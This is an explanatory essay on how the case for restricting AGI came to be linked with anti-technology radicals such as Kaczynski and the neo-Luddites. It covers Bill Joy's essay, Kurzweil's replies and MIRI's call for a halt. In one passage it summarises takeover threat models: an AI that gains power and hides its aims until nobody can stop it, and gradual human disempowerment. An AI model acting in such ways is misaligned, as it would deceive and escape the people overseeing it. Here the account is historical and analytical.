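# Association with anti-technology radicalism as a liability for arguments to restrict AGI

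## Restricting AGI and opposing technology: the terms and the claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Many who expect AGI think it could end in catastrophe, and some of them want governments to halt or slow its development. Such proposals first reached a wide public in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay that quoted the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people in a campaign against industrial society. Critics soon grouped the case for restricting AGI with hostility to technology in general. This grouping is odd, since many of the people who took the danger seriously early on were fairly extreme enthusiasts for technology. It may also have made those enthusiasts slower to call for restriction.

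### Restriction and its alternatives

*Restriction* covers any policy that halts, bans, delays or limits AGI development. A pause is temporary, a prohibition is permanent, and a conditional halt lasts until someone solves a stated problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, calls for a conditional halt to AI development, to last until researchers have solved the "alignment problem" of making a smarter-than-human system act in accordance with human values. In 2025, MIRI staff drafted an international agreement for such a halt.

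Policies also differ in breadth. Joy used *relinquishment* to mean choosing not to develop a technology, or even to pursue the knowledge behind it, because it is too dangerous. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred *fine-grained relinquishment*, in which developers give up specific capabilities while the wider field continues.

Supporters of *differential progress* instead try to speed up technology that improves safety relative to technology that threatens it, without stopping anyone's work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, held an early, related view. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) predicted that nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would lead to a short global war. He therefore wanted AI research to succeed first, but he refused to support any delay to nanotechnology. He accepted controls on the spread of dangerous technologies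 such as nuclear weapons, but thought that suppressing their development was suicidal.

In practice, a ban differs from differential progress because it requires coercion. Anyone can fund safety work without needing anything from a government and without being seen as an opponent of technology, but that work may not be finished in time.

### Luddites, neo-Luddites and bioconservatives

In everyday English a Luddite is someone who opposes technology as such, but the original Luddites had narrower complaints. Historian Kevin Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) describes them as mainly skilled textile workers in the Midlands and the North of England who, between 1811 and 1817, broke machines because employers were using them to drive down wages and make inferior goods. In Nottinghamshire, employers used wide knitting frames to make cheap material, which they cut and sewed into stockings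 instead of knitting each stocking whole. They also hired "colts", workers who had not served the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, attacked shearing frames that did the same job with less skill. Yorkshire Luddites also murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. But Binfield thinks wartime trade barriers and food prices did more than machinery to cause the unrest, and that machines were just the easiest target. He points out that the attacks ended when the government lifted the trade barriers, food prices eased and employers made some concessions, though spies and soldiers also helped end them.

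Documents of the time mostly support him. In a letter of February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate attributed the attacks chiefly to resentment of hosiers (stocking merchants) who paid less than the going price. The magistrate added that the frame-breakers seldom touched other property and had recently returned some cloth that one of them had taken. A reward poster from the same winter fits less well, because it concerns five frames smashed in the house of a knitter whose own workmen certified that the frames had been working at full price. Still, nobody in these papers objects to technology in general. Binfield considers any use of "Luddite" outside its historical setting a mistake, but some people still use it as an insult and others now want to reclaim it, as in Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025).

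The *neo-Luddites* are writers and activists, mainly since about 1990, who reject much of modern technology and often take the old name as a compliment. The psychologist Chellis Glendinning gave them a programme in *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (Glendinning, 1990). She insisted that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology" and listed technologies she favoured, such as solar and wind power and organic farming. But she also proposed to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic-engineering, electromagnetic and computer technologies, together with television. She held that dealing with pesticides or nuclear weapons one at a time would not be enough, because the problem was a whole worldview built on rationality, efficiency and the ownership of nature.

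The journalist Kirkpatrick Sale gave the movement a history in *Rebels Against the Future* (1995). Binfield remarks that the book recast the original Luddites as resisting technology generally. In an extract from a 1995 article based on the book, preserved by Elon University, Sale argues that industrialism itself endangers stable social and environmental life on the planet. Sale's *The Neo-Luddites* defines the movement broadly, including people whom asbestos had made ill, campaigners against nuclear power, saboteurs of logging equipment, and the essayist Wendell Berry, who wrote with a pencil and would not use a computer. It also includes Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted "a moratorium on progress" and accepted the name Luddite if that was what it took.

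Glendinning believed that computers sicken the people who make and use them, strengthen central political power and cut people off from direct experience. Sale named two "fatal flaws": computers serve large corporations and bureaucracies in ways that deepen inequality and environmental damage, and they come between people and nature. Neither set of objections includes the possibility that a computer might outthink its makers. A neo-Luddite of 1995 and a present-day advocate of an AGI ban might therefore want to stop the same laboratory for different reasons.

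*Bioconservatives* oppose using technology to alter or surpass human nature, usually on moral grounds. Their opponents, *transhumanists*, favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), by the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists Leon Kass, Francis Fukuyama, Jeremy Rifkin and the environmental writer Bill McKibben as bioconservatives, and says that they often argue for broad bans on human enhancement because they fear for human dignity. Bostrom was describing his opponents, and he called the group diverse. Rifkin and McKibben also appear in Sale's list of technology critics, so the two camps overlapped, but they were still distinct, since a person can object to redesigning children without objecting to looms or computers.

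### Theodore Kaczynski

Unlike all these writers, Kaczynski (1942–2023) murdered people. He went to Harvard at 16 to study mathematics, taught at the University of California at Berkeley, and later settled in a cabin near Lincoln, Montana, without electricity or plumbing. From 1978 he mailed or planted bombs, targeting what Smithsonian Magazine called "scientists, businessmen and others whose work enraged him". HISTORY.com's *Unabomber arrested* (2010) counts 16 bombs over some 17 years, with three people killed and 23 injured; the FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) puts the injured at 24.

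In 1995 Kaczynski sent out a 35,000-word essay explaining himself. The FBI's director and the US attorney general approved its publication, hoping a reader would recognise the author, and his brother David did. Agents arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, and he pleaded guilty in January 1998.

The essay's central argument was that the industrial and technological system had escaped human control and that human beings are badly suited to living in it. In GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Jordyn Abrams calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism and says such extremists believe in a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another. Anyone who believes this will want to get rid of the whole machine, whereas advocates of restricting AGI normally assume that one technology can be stopped while the others continue.

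Journalists had connected Kaczynski with the neo-Luddites well before Joy quoted him. *The Luddites are Back* (Bauerlein, 1996) suggested that Kaczynski could have taken some of his points straight from Sale's books, or from the writings of Glendinning, Rifkin or McKibben. Sale had made the connection easy to draw. After the FBI sent him Kaczynski's essay for an opinion, he wrote in *The Nation* that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", though he complained about the prose. Sale had also taken a sledgehammer to a computer on a public stage that January, which probably strengthened the association.

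### The pro-technology risk researchers

Association with anti-technology radicals may have put off *pro-technology risk researchers*, who warned that AGI could be catastrophic but held that technology in general is good. Several of them met on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom joined in the 1990s, as did his fellow Swede and later colleague Anders Sandberg. Yudkowsky posted there too. He traced his community's origins through anarcho-capitalism and libertarian science fiction, said that its members felt strongly about any attempt to suppress technology, and named Luddites as the people they "universally despised".

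People on the list could still raise the subject of restriction. In September 1999, months before Joy's essay, a member named Edwin Evans wrote that he would not protest if governments banned the development of molecular assemblers, the machines central to nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that attempts to suppress dangerous technologies only make matters worse, and suggested making this a principle of the movement. He was answering both Evans and a transhumanist web page whose author wanted AI research "curbed if necessary". Other members disagreed. A poster called den Otter (1999) thought that letting Yudkowsky build his AI would probably kill everyone, and one reply on the list called his principle "defeatist" and cited the control of nuclear weapons as a success. The list was a friendly place for transhumanists, though, and what members said there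 may be a poor guide to what they would say to a newspaper.

Two organisations grew out of these circles. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that such a system might not share human values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. It took the name MIRI in 2013 and now asks for a halt to AI development.

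Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin, and it closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement. He dates its turn towards AI to about 2011, while Bostrom was writing the book that became *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute's staff therefore spent their early years on the question that Bostrom had debated with the bioconservatives. If they then avoided anything resembling a bioconservative ban, disagreement with the bioconservatives would explain it at least as well as embarrassment.

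### The deterrence claim

The *deterrence claim* is that association with anti-technology radicals made pro-technology risk researchers less willing to consider or back restriction. It is a chain of three links:

1. People publicly tied the restriction of AGI to anti-technology radicals.
2. Researchers noticed the tie and minded it.
3. Minding it changed what they advocated, beyond what their other reasons would have done.

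Public association is the easiest part to establish. It requires dated texts that link arguments for restricting AGI to anti-technology radicalism, preferably published where the researchers would have seen them. Bauerlein's article is not enough by itself, because it links Kaczynski to the neo-Luddites but does not discuss AGI.

Showing that researchers minded being associated with anti-technology radicals requires their own words, preferably written at the time rather than recalled twenty years later. Contempt for Luddites is also different from fear of being taken for one. Yudkowsky did worry in print about his movement's image. He expected "loonies" with mystical ideas to attach themselves to it and wanted to keep the concept clean. But he expressed only scorn for Luddites, and since he opposed all suppression of technology, he had little reason to think anyone would mistake him for one.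 A person might also avoid a conclusion because people he despises hold it, regardless of what others would think of him. That would count as deterrence too, and it would leave even less evidence.

The effect on what researchers advocated is by far the hardest part of the claim to assess, because it depends on what they would have said if nobody had made the association. A researcher who was already convinced that a ban could not work might have hated being called a Luddite without changing what he advocated. After describing his community's libertarian ancestry, Yudkowsky remarked that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gave separate reasons, including that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists. People are good at finding reasons for what they were already disposed to think, as a sceptic might object, but this applies to every position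 in the debate.

Better evidence would be a researcher who favoured restriction in private but kept quiet about it in public, or a draft from which an author cut a call for restriction and said why. A change of position would also be evidence if it came when the stigma faded and nothing else had changed. MIRI's reversal resembles such a case, but MIRI attributes it to slow progress on alignment and the prospect that companies will build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, and those reasons would have been enough to change its position.

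### A cost and a flaw

The association may be a liability in two senses. It may deprive people who argue for restriction of funding, allies or a hearing, or it may reveal a flaw in their argument. *Guilt by association* means rejecting a claim because of who else holds it, not because of the evidence. It can do the first kind of harm even when the argument has no flaw, because whether AGI would be dangerous does not depend on what Kaczynski thought about it.

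In real cases, guilt by association is often mixed with sound objections. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, writes that after the Holocaust most people came to feel an "instinctive revulsion" at any idea that seemed connected with Nazism, and that eugenics in all its forms lost its standing. This was partly association, but American authorities had also forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963, which was wrong regardless of any connection with Nazism. The corresponding test for an argument to restrict AGI is whether it relies on a premise taken from the radicals. If an advocate could defend an AGI ban only by holding that modern technology is a single system and harmful as a whole, objections to Kaczynski's view would apply to the advocate's too. They would not apply to an advocate who argues only from the dangers of AGI.

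Association with anti-technology radicals does not necessarily weaken the case for restricting AGI. Scholars of social movements use the term *radical flank effect* for the way a movement's extreme members change support for its moderates. Extremists may discredit the moderates, or they may make the moderates seem more reasonable to deal with.

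## The Unabomber manifesto's passage on machine control and how it reached AI debates

Only three paragraphs of Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995; "FC" was his pen name), entered the argument about AI. These are paragraphs 172 to 174, on machine control, in a part headed "The Future". The manifesto has 232 numbered paragraphs, according to *Unabomber Condensed*, an abridgement that Agenda Publications released the following month. A reader can therefore know the passage well but almost nothing else of the manifesto, as was probably true of many readers of Joy's essay.

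### Paragraphs 172 to 174

Kaczynski supposes, without arguing for it, that computer scientists succeed in building intelligent machines that do everything better than human beings. He reasons that large organised systems of machines would then do all the work, and that either the machines would make their own decisions without human oversight or some human beings would keep control of them.

Suppose the machines decide. Kaczynski refuses to predict what they would do, because he thinks nobody can guess how such machines would behave. He says only that the human race would be at their mercy. He then answers the natural objection that people would never be foolish enough to give machines all the power. In his account they never make that choice, because the power passes in small steps:

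1. Society and its problems become more complex while machines become more intelligent.
2. People let machines make more of their decisions, because the machines' decisions turn out better.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep everything running are too complex for human beings to make intelligently, and the machines are in effective control.
4. People can no longer switch the machines off, since they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

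Kaczynski says he is not predicting a revolt in which machines "willfully seize power". His argument does not require the machines to be conscious, hostile or even mistaken. It is strongest if they make good decisions, since people would be unlikely to come to depend on machines that made bad ones.

If humans keep control of the machines, Kaczynski expects the average man to control his own car and personal computer while a tiny elite controls the large systems. He says this is already the case, but better techniques would give the elite a firmer hold on everyone else, and it would no longer need their work, making the masses "superfluous". A ruthless elite might kill them, and a humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, and send the dissatisfied for treatment. Kaczynski thinks people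 in such a world might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

Almost anyone would object to extermination, but to find the liberals' world as intolerable as Kaczynski did, a reader needs something like his theory of the "power process". This part of the passage therefore depends on the rest of his doctrine. The theory, set out in paragraph 33, is that human beings have a need, probably biological, for goals that take effort, for reaching at least some of them and, in most cases, for autonomy in doing so. Paragraph 174 uses the phrase without explaining it, so people who read the passage as an excerpt met Kaczynski's own term without a definition. A reader can reject the theory and still dislike the idea of living at the mercy of people who don't need them.

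Kaczynski's argument about dependence also has a gap. People already depend on things they cannot safely switch off, such as the electricity grid, and are mostly glad to have them. Dependence on machines is a disaster only if the machines might misuse their position, and his only reason to expect this is that nobody can tell how they would behave.

Later writers on AI risk tried to supply the reason. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued that a system far more intelligent than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, would have reason to gain power and conceal its aims until nobody could stop it. This comes close to the deliberate seizure of power that Kaczynski set aside, though it requires no malice. Others, like Kaczynski, described a gradual loss of control. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes two ways things might go wrong. In one,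 machines pursue whatever people can measure, and people slowly lose control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and participation, and that AI could remove this need without any sudden takeover. Their argument partly resembles both of Kaczynski's scenarios, since ordinary people lose their leverage when nobody needs them, and those at the top may lose control too.

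The resemblance does not show that anyone borrowed from Kaczynski, because the idea is much older than he was. In 1863, Samuel Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day.

### What the rest of the manifesto demands

Paragraphs 172 to 174 make no recommendations, so they contain no call for violence or for the end of industry. Kaczynski makes his recommendations elsewhere in the manifesto, and they are extreme. In paragraph 4 he advocates a revolution against the industrial system and says the revolution "may or may not make use of violence". In paragraph 166 he tells revolutionaries to increase the stresses within society until it breaks down, and then to make sure that nobody can rebuild it: "The factories should be destroyed, technical books burned, etc." He accepts that a sudden breakdown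 would kill many people, because the world cannot feed its population without advanced technology. In a passage that Agenda reprinted, he explains that "we've had to kill people" to get his message before the public.

Kaczynski's case against technology depended little on AI. In paragraph 175 he supposes that computer scientists fail to develop it. Machines still take over the simpler tasks, so less able people cannot find work, while those who keep their jobs must become ever more specialised and docile. He next considers a mixture in which machines do the important work and people shine each other's shoes. He can think of no plausible outcome that is more palatable, and in paragraph 179 he concludes that it would be better "to dump the whole stinking system". He would therefore have wanted to destroy industrial society even if he had been certain that nobody could build AGI, whereas someone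 who wants to stop AGI because it might kill everyone would then have no reason to call for restrictions.

Kaczynski moved from particular dangers to total abolition by claiming, in paragraph 200, that modern technology is so unified that anyone who keeps some of it must keep most of it. His answer to the problem of rival countries would be of no use to an advocate of an AGI treaty. He conceded that dictators might come to dominate the world if democracies gave up technology. But he called the risk worth taking because he thought the difference between a democratic and a dictatorial industrial society was small compared with the difference between having industry and not having it.

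In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) rejected Kaczynski's theory as a whole because it relied on implausible philosophical premises, but he thought several of Kaczynski's worries about technology deserved serious attention. He added that prominent defenders of human enhancement, including Bostrom, had come to share some of these worries.

### Where Kaczynski found his ideas

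Journalists in the 1990s guessed at Kaczynski's reading from the manifesto itself. From this, Bauerlein suggested that Kaczynski could have lifted points from Sale or Glendinning. The political theorist Sean Fleming later worked from better evidence, including copies of the journals, notes and drafts that the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin. According to UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021), Fleming's study *The Unabomber and the Origins of Anti-Tech Radicalism* (2021) traced the manifesto's main ideas to three academics: the French thinker Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman.

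Fleming's *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024) traces Kaczynski's critique of technology mainly to Ellul, a man of the left who counted Marx among his influences. Kaczynski took the power process from Morris and Seligman, along with "surrogate activity", his name for hobbies, sport or research that people take up because survival no longer takes much effort. "Oversocialization", meaning excessive training in social norms, appears to come from the biologist René Dubos. The dates also count against Bauerlein's suggestion. An essay Kaczynski wrote in 1972 already contains many of the manifesto's central ideas, eighteen years before Glendinning's manifesto and twenty-three before Sale's history of the Luddites. Kaczynski and the neo-Luddites held similar views, but he did not get his from them.

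None of these influences was a computer scientist. Kaczynski's forecast about intelligent machines applies a theory he had already formed on other grounds. The manifesto's central argument is that the system is uncontrolled and people are unsuited to it. Fleming picks out three further claims: that the system's development will end in humanity's destruction or total subordination, that only a revolution can prevent this, and that left-wing activism distracts people from the problem. Of all these claims, an advocate of restricting AGI needs only the one about catastrophe, made conditional and limited to one technology.

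### From Kurzweil's preprint to *Wired*

The passage reached technologists through Ray Kurzweil, who wanted more AI. In the autumn of 1998, Kurzweil joined Bill Joy and the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar after all three had spoken at a technology conference. Joy (2000) writes in *Why the future doesn't need us* that he had until then thought of sentient robots as science fiction. Kurzweil told him that they were a near-term possibility and gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in which he looked forward to humans gaining near immortality by merging with their machines.

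In the book, Kurzweil printed Kaczynski's passage under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge" and named its author only on the following page. The heading, which is not in the manifesto, presents three paragraphs about the control of intelligent machines as a Luddite argument. Kurzweil, an AI enthusiast, had therefore made this connection in print before Joy published anything on the subject. The excerpt is nearly word for word, without the paragraph numbers. Joy's reproduction of it stops at the end of paragraph 174, just before Kaczynski supposes that AI fails and well before he proposes abandoning the technological system.

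Joy found this the most troubling passage in Kurzweil's book. He handed the book to friends, let them read the quotation, and then watched them discover who had written it. This was a rough experiment on guilt by association, since the same people judged the same words with and without the author's name, but Joy never says how they reacted when they found out.

He does report a reply from Danny Hillis, a computer designer whose judgement he particularly respected, to Kurzweil's vision of people merging with robots. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as reassurance, but Kaczynski saw gradual change as the danger. In an earlier part of the manifesto, on techniques for controlling behaviour, he had written that the public would never resist effectively because each advance would be small.

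### How Joy handled the quotation

Joy condemned Kaczynski's bombings as murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt he could easily have been the next target. But he also wrote of Kaczynski, "He is clearly a Luddite, but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument", and somewhat reluctantly granted "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

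This is logically sound, and the word "single" limits what Joy conceded. But he does not tell his readers what the rest of the manifesto demands. His note on the source covers the newspapers' decision to publish under threat and quotes Gelernter, who would have advised against publishing. Readers would have had to find the manifesto and work out for themselves which of Kaczynski's views Joy accepted and which he rejected along with the murders.

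Joy was more careful about his own reputation. He described a childhood of science fiction, nights spent programming at Berkeley, his version of the Unix operating system, the founding of Sun and his work on microprocessors and Java. He then wrote, "I trust it is clear that I am not a Luddite", and added that the Industrial Revolution has immeasurably improved everyone's life. Kaczynski's manifesto opens by calling the same revolution a disaster, so the two men held opposite views of technology in general. Joy also defended others against the label. When a newspaper headline about genetically engineered rice blamed "the Luddites", he asked whether his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had written about the dangers of such crops, were Luddites, and answered "Certainly not." He wrote that even his grandmother, who distrusted antibiotics, was not an enemy of progress.

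This defence is odd. Joy had just said that an argument does not fail just because a Luddite makes it, yet he then went to some trouble to show that he was not a Luddite. He presumably knew that readers would be less strict about logic than he was. He was also answering a charge that he expected and had perhaps already heard in conversation.

Joy clearly noticed the association and minded it, but he still recommended relinquishment in the same essay, in a magazine that his own profession read. He had never belonged to the transhumanist circles from which many of the pro-technology risk researchers came, though, and as a co-founder of Sun he could withstand name-calling. A young researcher looking for funding might have weighed the risk differently.

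### Whether Joy needed Kaczynski

Around the same time, Joy read *Robot* by Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's large robotics programme, and found it "surprisingly supportive of Kaczynski's argument". Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. In a completely free market, he wrote, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes and laws might delay this, perhaps for a long while. Joy understood him to believe that robots would eventually succeed humanity.

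Moravec, a leading roboticist who had hurt nobody, made a more alarming forecast than Kaczynski's. But his forecast lacks the slide into dependence, in which each step is sensible and nobody is to blame. Joy could have found that idea outside the manifesto, since he quotes from George Dyson's history of such ideas, which takes its title from Butler's letter.

Most of Joy's own argument has little to do with the passage. He treats it as a general point about unintended consequences, with antibiotic-resistant bacteria as his example. His main fear is that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology can all copy themselves, so one accident, or one malicious person with the right knowledge, could cause huge destruction. Kaczynski's three paragraphs do not mention self-replication. Joy's essay uses him more as an example of the malicious person: "We're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician,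 not a molecular biologist." Kaczynski therefore appears in the essay both as a man whose warning deserves a hearing and as the kind of person Joy warns about, which cannot have helped readers separate the argument from its author.

Joy's argument did not depend on the quotation, but he was describing how he became worried, and by his account this passage had troubled him most. If he had left it out and a critic had later found the preprint, the omission would have looked worse than the quotation. Including it also made the essay harder to ignore, since readers of *Wired* were surprised in much the same way as his friends had been.

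### Reactions, and Kevin Kelly's reading

By 2000, American commentators had already used Kaczynski's name to attack political opponents. Fleming describes how conservative commentators blamed environmentalists for the Unabomber in 1995, partly in retaliation for the left's attempts to blame Republicans for the Oklahoma City bombing. Tony Snow, a television host who had written speeches for the first President Bush, thought the manifesto sounded like Al Gore's book on the environment. But the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who had no sympathy for the manifesto's ideas, called its language "clear, precise and calm" in *The New York Times* in 1998 while arguing that Kaczynski was sane.

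The headlines of the first newspaper reports on Joy's essay identified him as an insider. Joel Garreau's in *The Washington Post* was *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, and John Markoff's in *The New York Times* was *Technologists Get a Warning and a Plea From One of Their Own*. Neither presents Joy as an enemy of technology, though headlines are weak evidence of what readers thought. The researchers John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid objected that he had ignored how society shapes and slows technology. The title of their reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, places him closer to Kurzweil than to Kaczynski. Kurzweil and the transhumanist philosopher Max More also replied that year, and mainly discussed whether relinquishment could work.

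Joy also recorded that, before the essay appeared, many people who knew about the dangers seemed "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they said that none of this was new, that experts had already written about it, and that universities were full of bioethicists who studied it. He does not report anyone saying that the subject belonged to cranks or Luddites, though people might not have admitted that this was why they stayed silent.

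Some readers still accept parts of the manifesto and reject others. One commenter on the UnHerd article agreed that technology forms a system outside human control and that people are maladapted to it, but called the revolutionary conclusion "violent criminal madness". Another commenter called Kaczynski a prophet and martyr.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, accepted and rejected different parts of the manifesto than Joy did. He titled a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010) "The Unabomber Was Right". Kelly believes that technology as a whole, which he calls the "technium", is a self-sustaining system with tendencies of its own, and he thought Kaczynski had seen this more clearly than most. But he rejected the judgement that the system takes freedom away. He thought it adds to freedom by multiplying the ways a person can live, even though each comes with constraints.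 He observed that most people who have the choice move towards cities and machines, and that very few want to live as Kaczynski did in his cabin.

Kelly could probably use a title like that because he was recommending more technology, but it would have been reckless for someone proposing a ban. His agreement with Kaczynski is still more awkward for advocates of restriction than Joy's was. Joy adopted Kaczynski's forecast about intelligent machines, which an advocate can defend without defending the rest of the manifesto. Kelly accepted the theory that all technology forms a single interdependent system. If that theory is right, it may not be possible to stop AGI and keep other technology.

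## Whether one technology can be given up without giving up the rest

Kaczynski argued that modern technology is a single system because its parts depend on one another and because no restraint on a single part can last. Anyone who wants to stop AGI but keep the rest of modern technology has to answer both arguments.

### Kaczynski's argument in steps

Kaczynski argues in paragraph 121 of his manifesto (The Washington Post, 1995) that nobody can get rid of the "bad" parts of technology and keep the "good" ones, because the parts depend on one another. His example is medicine. He says medical progress depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and advanced treatments need costly equipment that only a rich, technologically progressive society can provide.

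Kaczynski argues that even if a society banned something harmful, such as the genetic engineering of human beings, the ban would eventually fail, because laws and customs always change, while the technology "would remain waiting". He expects reformers to relax after a victory and turn to pleasanter things while scientists keep working. He also argues that each new advance looks desirable by itself, and admits that resisting the telephone would have been absurd. He compares the process to a strong man who repeatedly demands his weak neighbour's land, each time settling for half of what he asked, until he has all of it.

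With a judgement about value added, the whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The parts of modern technology depend on one another.
2. A society therefore cannot remove a harmful part and keep the beneficial ones.
3. Even if it could ban one part, the ban would eventually fail, because social arrangements are temporary and technical knowledge is permanent.
4. A society must therefore accept nearly all of modern technology or give up nearly all of it.
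5. Modern technology as a whole does more harm than good.
6. A society should therefore give up nearly all of it.

One technology's dependence on another is weak evidence that the two are inseparable, because the dependence often runs in only one direction. Medicine depends on chemistry, but a country that gave up heart transplants would still have chemists. Kaczynski's own example later in the manifesto, the refrigerator, likewise depends on factory-made parts, a generator and a great deal of copper wire, none of which depends on refrigerators. A society that gives up a technology also loses whatever it has built on it, but nobody has yet built anything on AGI.

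A better version of the argument, though Kaczynski did not put it this way, is that to prevent people from building something, a government may have to control the necessary materials and skills, which may have many other uses. On this version, the harm a ban would do depends on the technology, so it has to be assessed case by case.

The claim that restraints always fail is harder to test, since Kaczynski could answer any example by saying that the ban has not failed yet. But in paragraph 139 of his manifesto he allowed that a rational plan might one day settle environmental problems, because that is in the system's long-term interest, whereas preserving freedom is not. An AGI that escaped human control would threaten governments and companies along with everyone else, so by his reasoning restricting it looks more like protecting the environment than preserving freedom.

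Moen focuses his criticism on the judgement that technology does more harm than good. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* he points out that Kaczynski counts only the harms. Kaczynski grants that "primitive man" was powerless against disease but says that he could accept it stoically. Kaczynski never considers whether a modern office worker might be stoic about bureaucracy. Moen also notes that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. Someone who rejects the judgement that technology does more harm than good could still accept the earlier steps, and would then conclude that society should keep nearly all of its technology.

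### Kurzweil's agreement with Kaczynski

In *Promise and Peril*, a rebuttal of Joy published in October 2000, Ray Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's passage about medicine almost in full. He attributed it to "one observer" and then revealed that the observer was Kaczynski, much as he had done with the machine-control passage in his own book. Kurzweil wrote that one might properly resist Kaczynski as an authority, but that Kaczynski was right about "the deeply entangled nature of the benefits and risks of technology". He said they disagreed about the balance between the two.

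Kaczynski and Kurzweil both believed that one technology can't be given up without giving up the rest, a theory that makes a narrow ban look like an attack on all technology. They disagreed about whether technology as a whole was good, so Kaczynski wanted to destroy it and Kurzweil wanted to keep it. Joy was accused of Luddism, but he needed the theory to be false because he proposed giving up only certain technologies.

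Kurzweil did not reject relinquishment altogether. He asked at what level it should apply, and considered three:

- *Everything.* This was Kaczynski's position, and Kurzweil called it neither desirable nor feasible.
- *Whole fields, such as nanotechnology.* Kurzweil took this to be Joy's position. He thought it untenable because nanotechnology is just the result of a trend towards miniaturisation that runs through all of technology, and many separate projects are pursuing it for different purposes.
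- *Specific capabilities.* This was his own choice, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment.

Kurzweil's main example of a specific capability came from a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, an organisation founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Nanotechnologists following it would not develop physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also mentioned a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. Under a design by Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnologist, replicators would have to fetch the instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance as well.

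He argued that broader bans would lead to deaths and push research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that all bioengineered treatments had been cancelled because somebody might misuse the technology, though Joy had not proposed cancelling them.

Kurzweil's position is not quite consistent. Foresight's guideline tries to remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good, so it cannot work if nobody can do that. He presumably meant something weaker than the passage he quoted, namely that benefits and dangers tend to come from the same fields of research. This is true, but it is compatible with many bans. He more or less acknowledged this when he wrote that he and Joy differed only on the "granularity" of relinquishment.

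All his examples of fine-grained relinquishment come from nanotechnology, and it is not obvious what the equivalent for AGI would be. A tiny machine can be useful without being able to copy itself in the wild, but the same general ability that would make an AGI useful would also make it dangerous. A rule against AI systems that modify themselves might be the closest equivalent to Foresight's guideline, but a system could be dangerous without modifying itself.

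### What Joy proposed

Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge" but never listed them. Kurzweil described him as wanting to halt research in broad fields, but Joy clearly did not want to end genetic engineering. He said in his essay that rice genetically engineered to contain added vitamin A was probably a good thing, if its developers took proper care. He thought people would understand what to relinquish if they could agree, as a species, on what they wanted. The proposal therefore didn't specify what to give up, which was its most important part, and critics could fill the gap with whatever they found easiest to attack.

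Joy settled on relinquishment after rejecting the alternatives. One was to leave Earth, but that would abandon most people and might bring the same dangers along. Another was to build defences. Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system of tiny machines to protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere itself.

Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had stopped developing unilaterally and without preconditions. He explained that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so developing them would have added to the threats against the country. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. He hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons would help build "a habit of relinquishing dangerous technologies", though he acknowledged that the US Senate had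 recently rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests.

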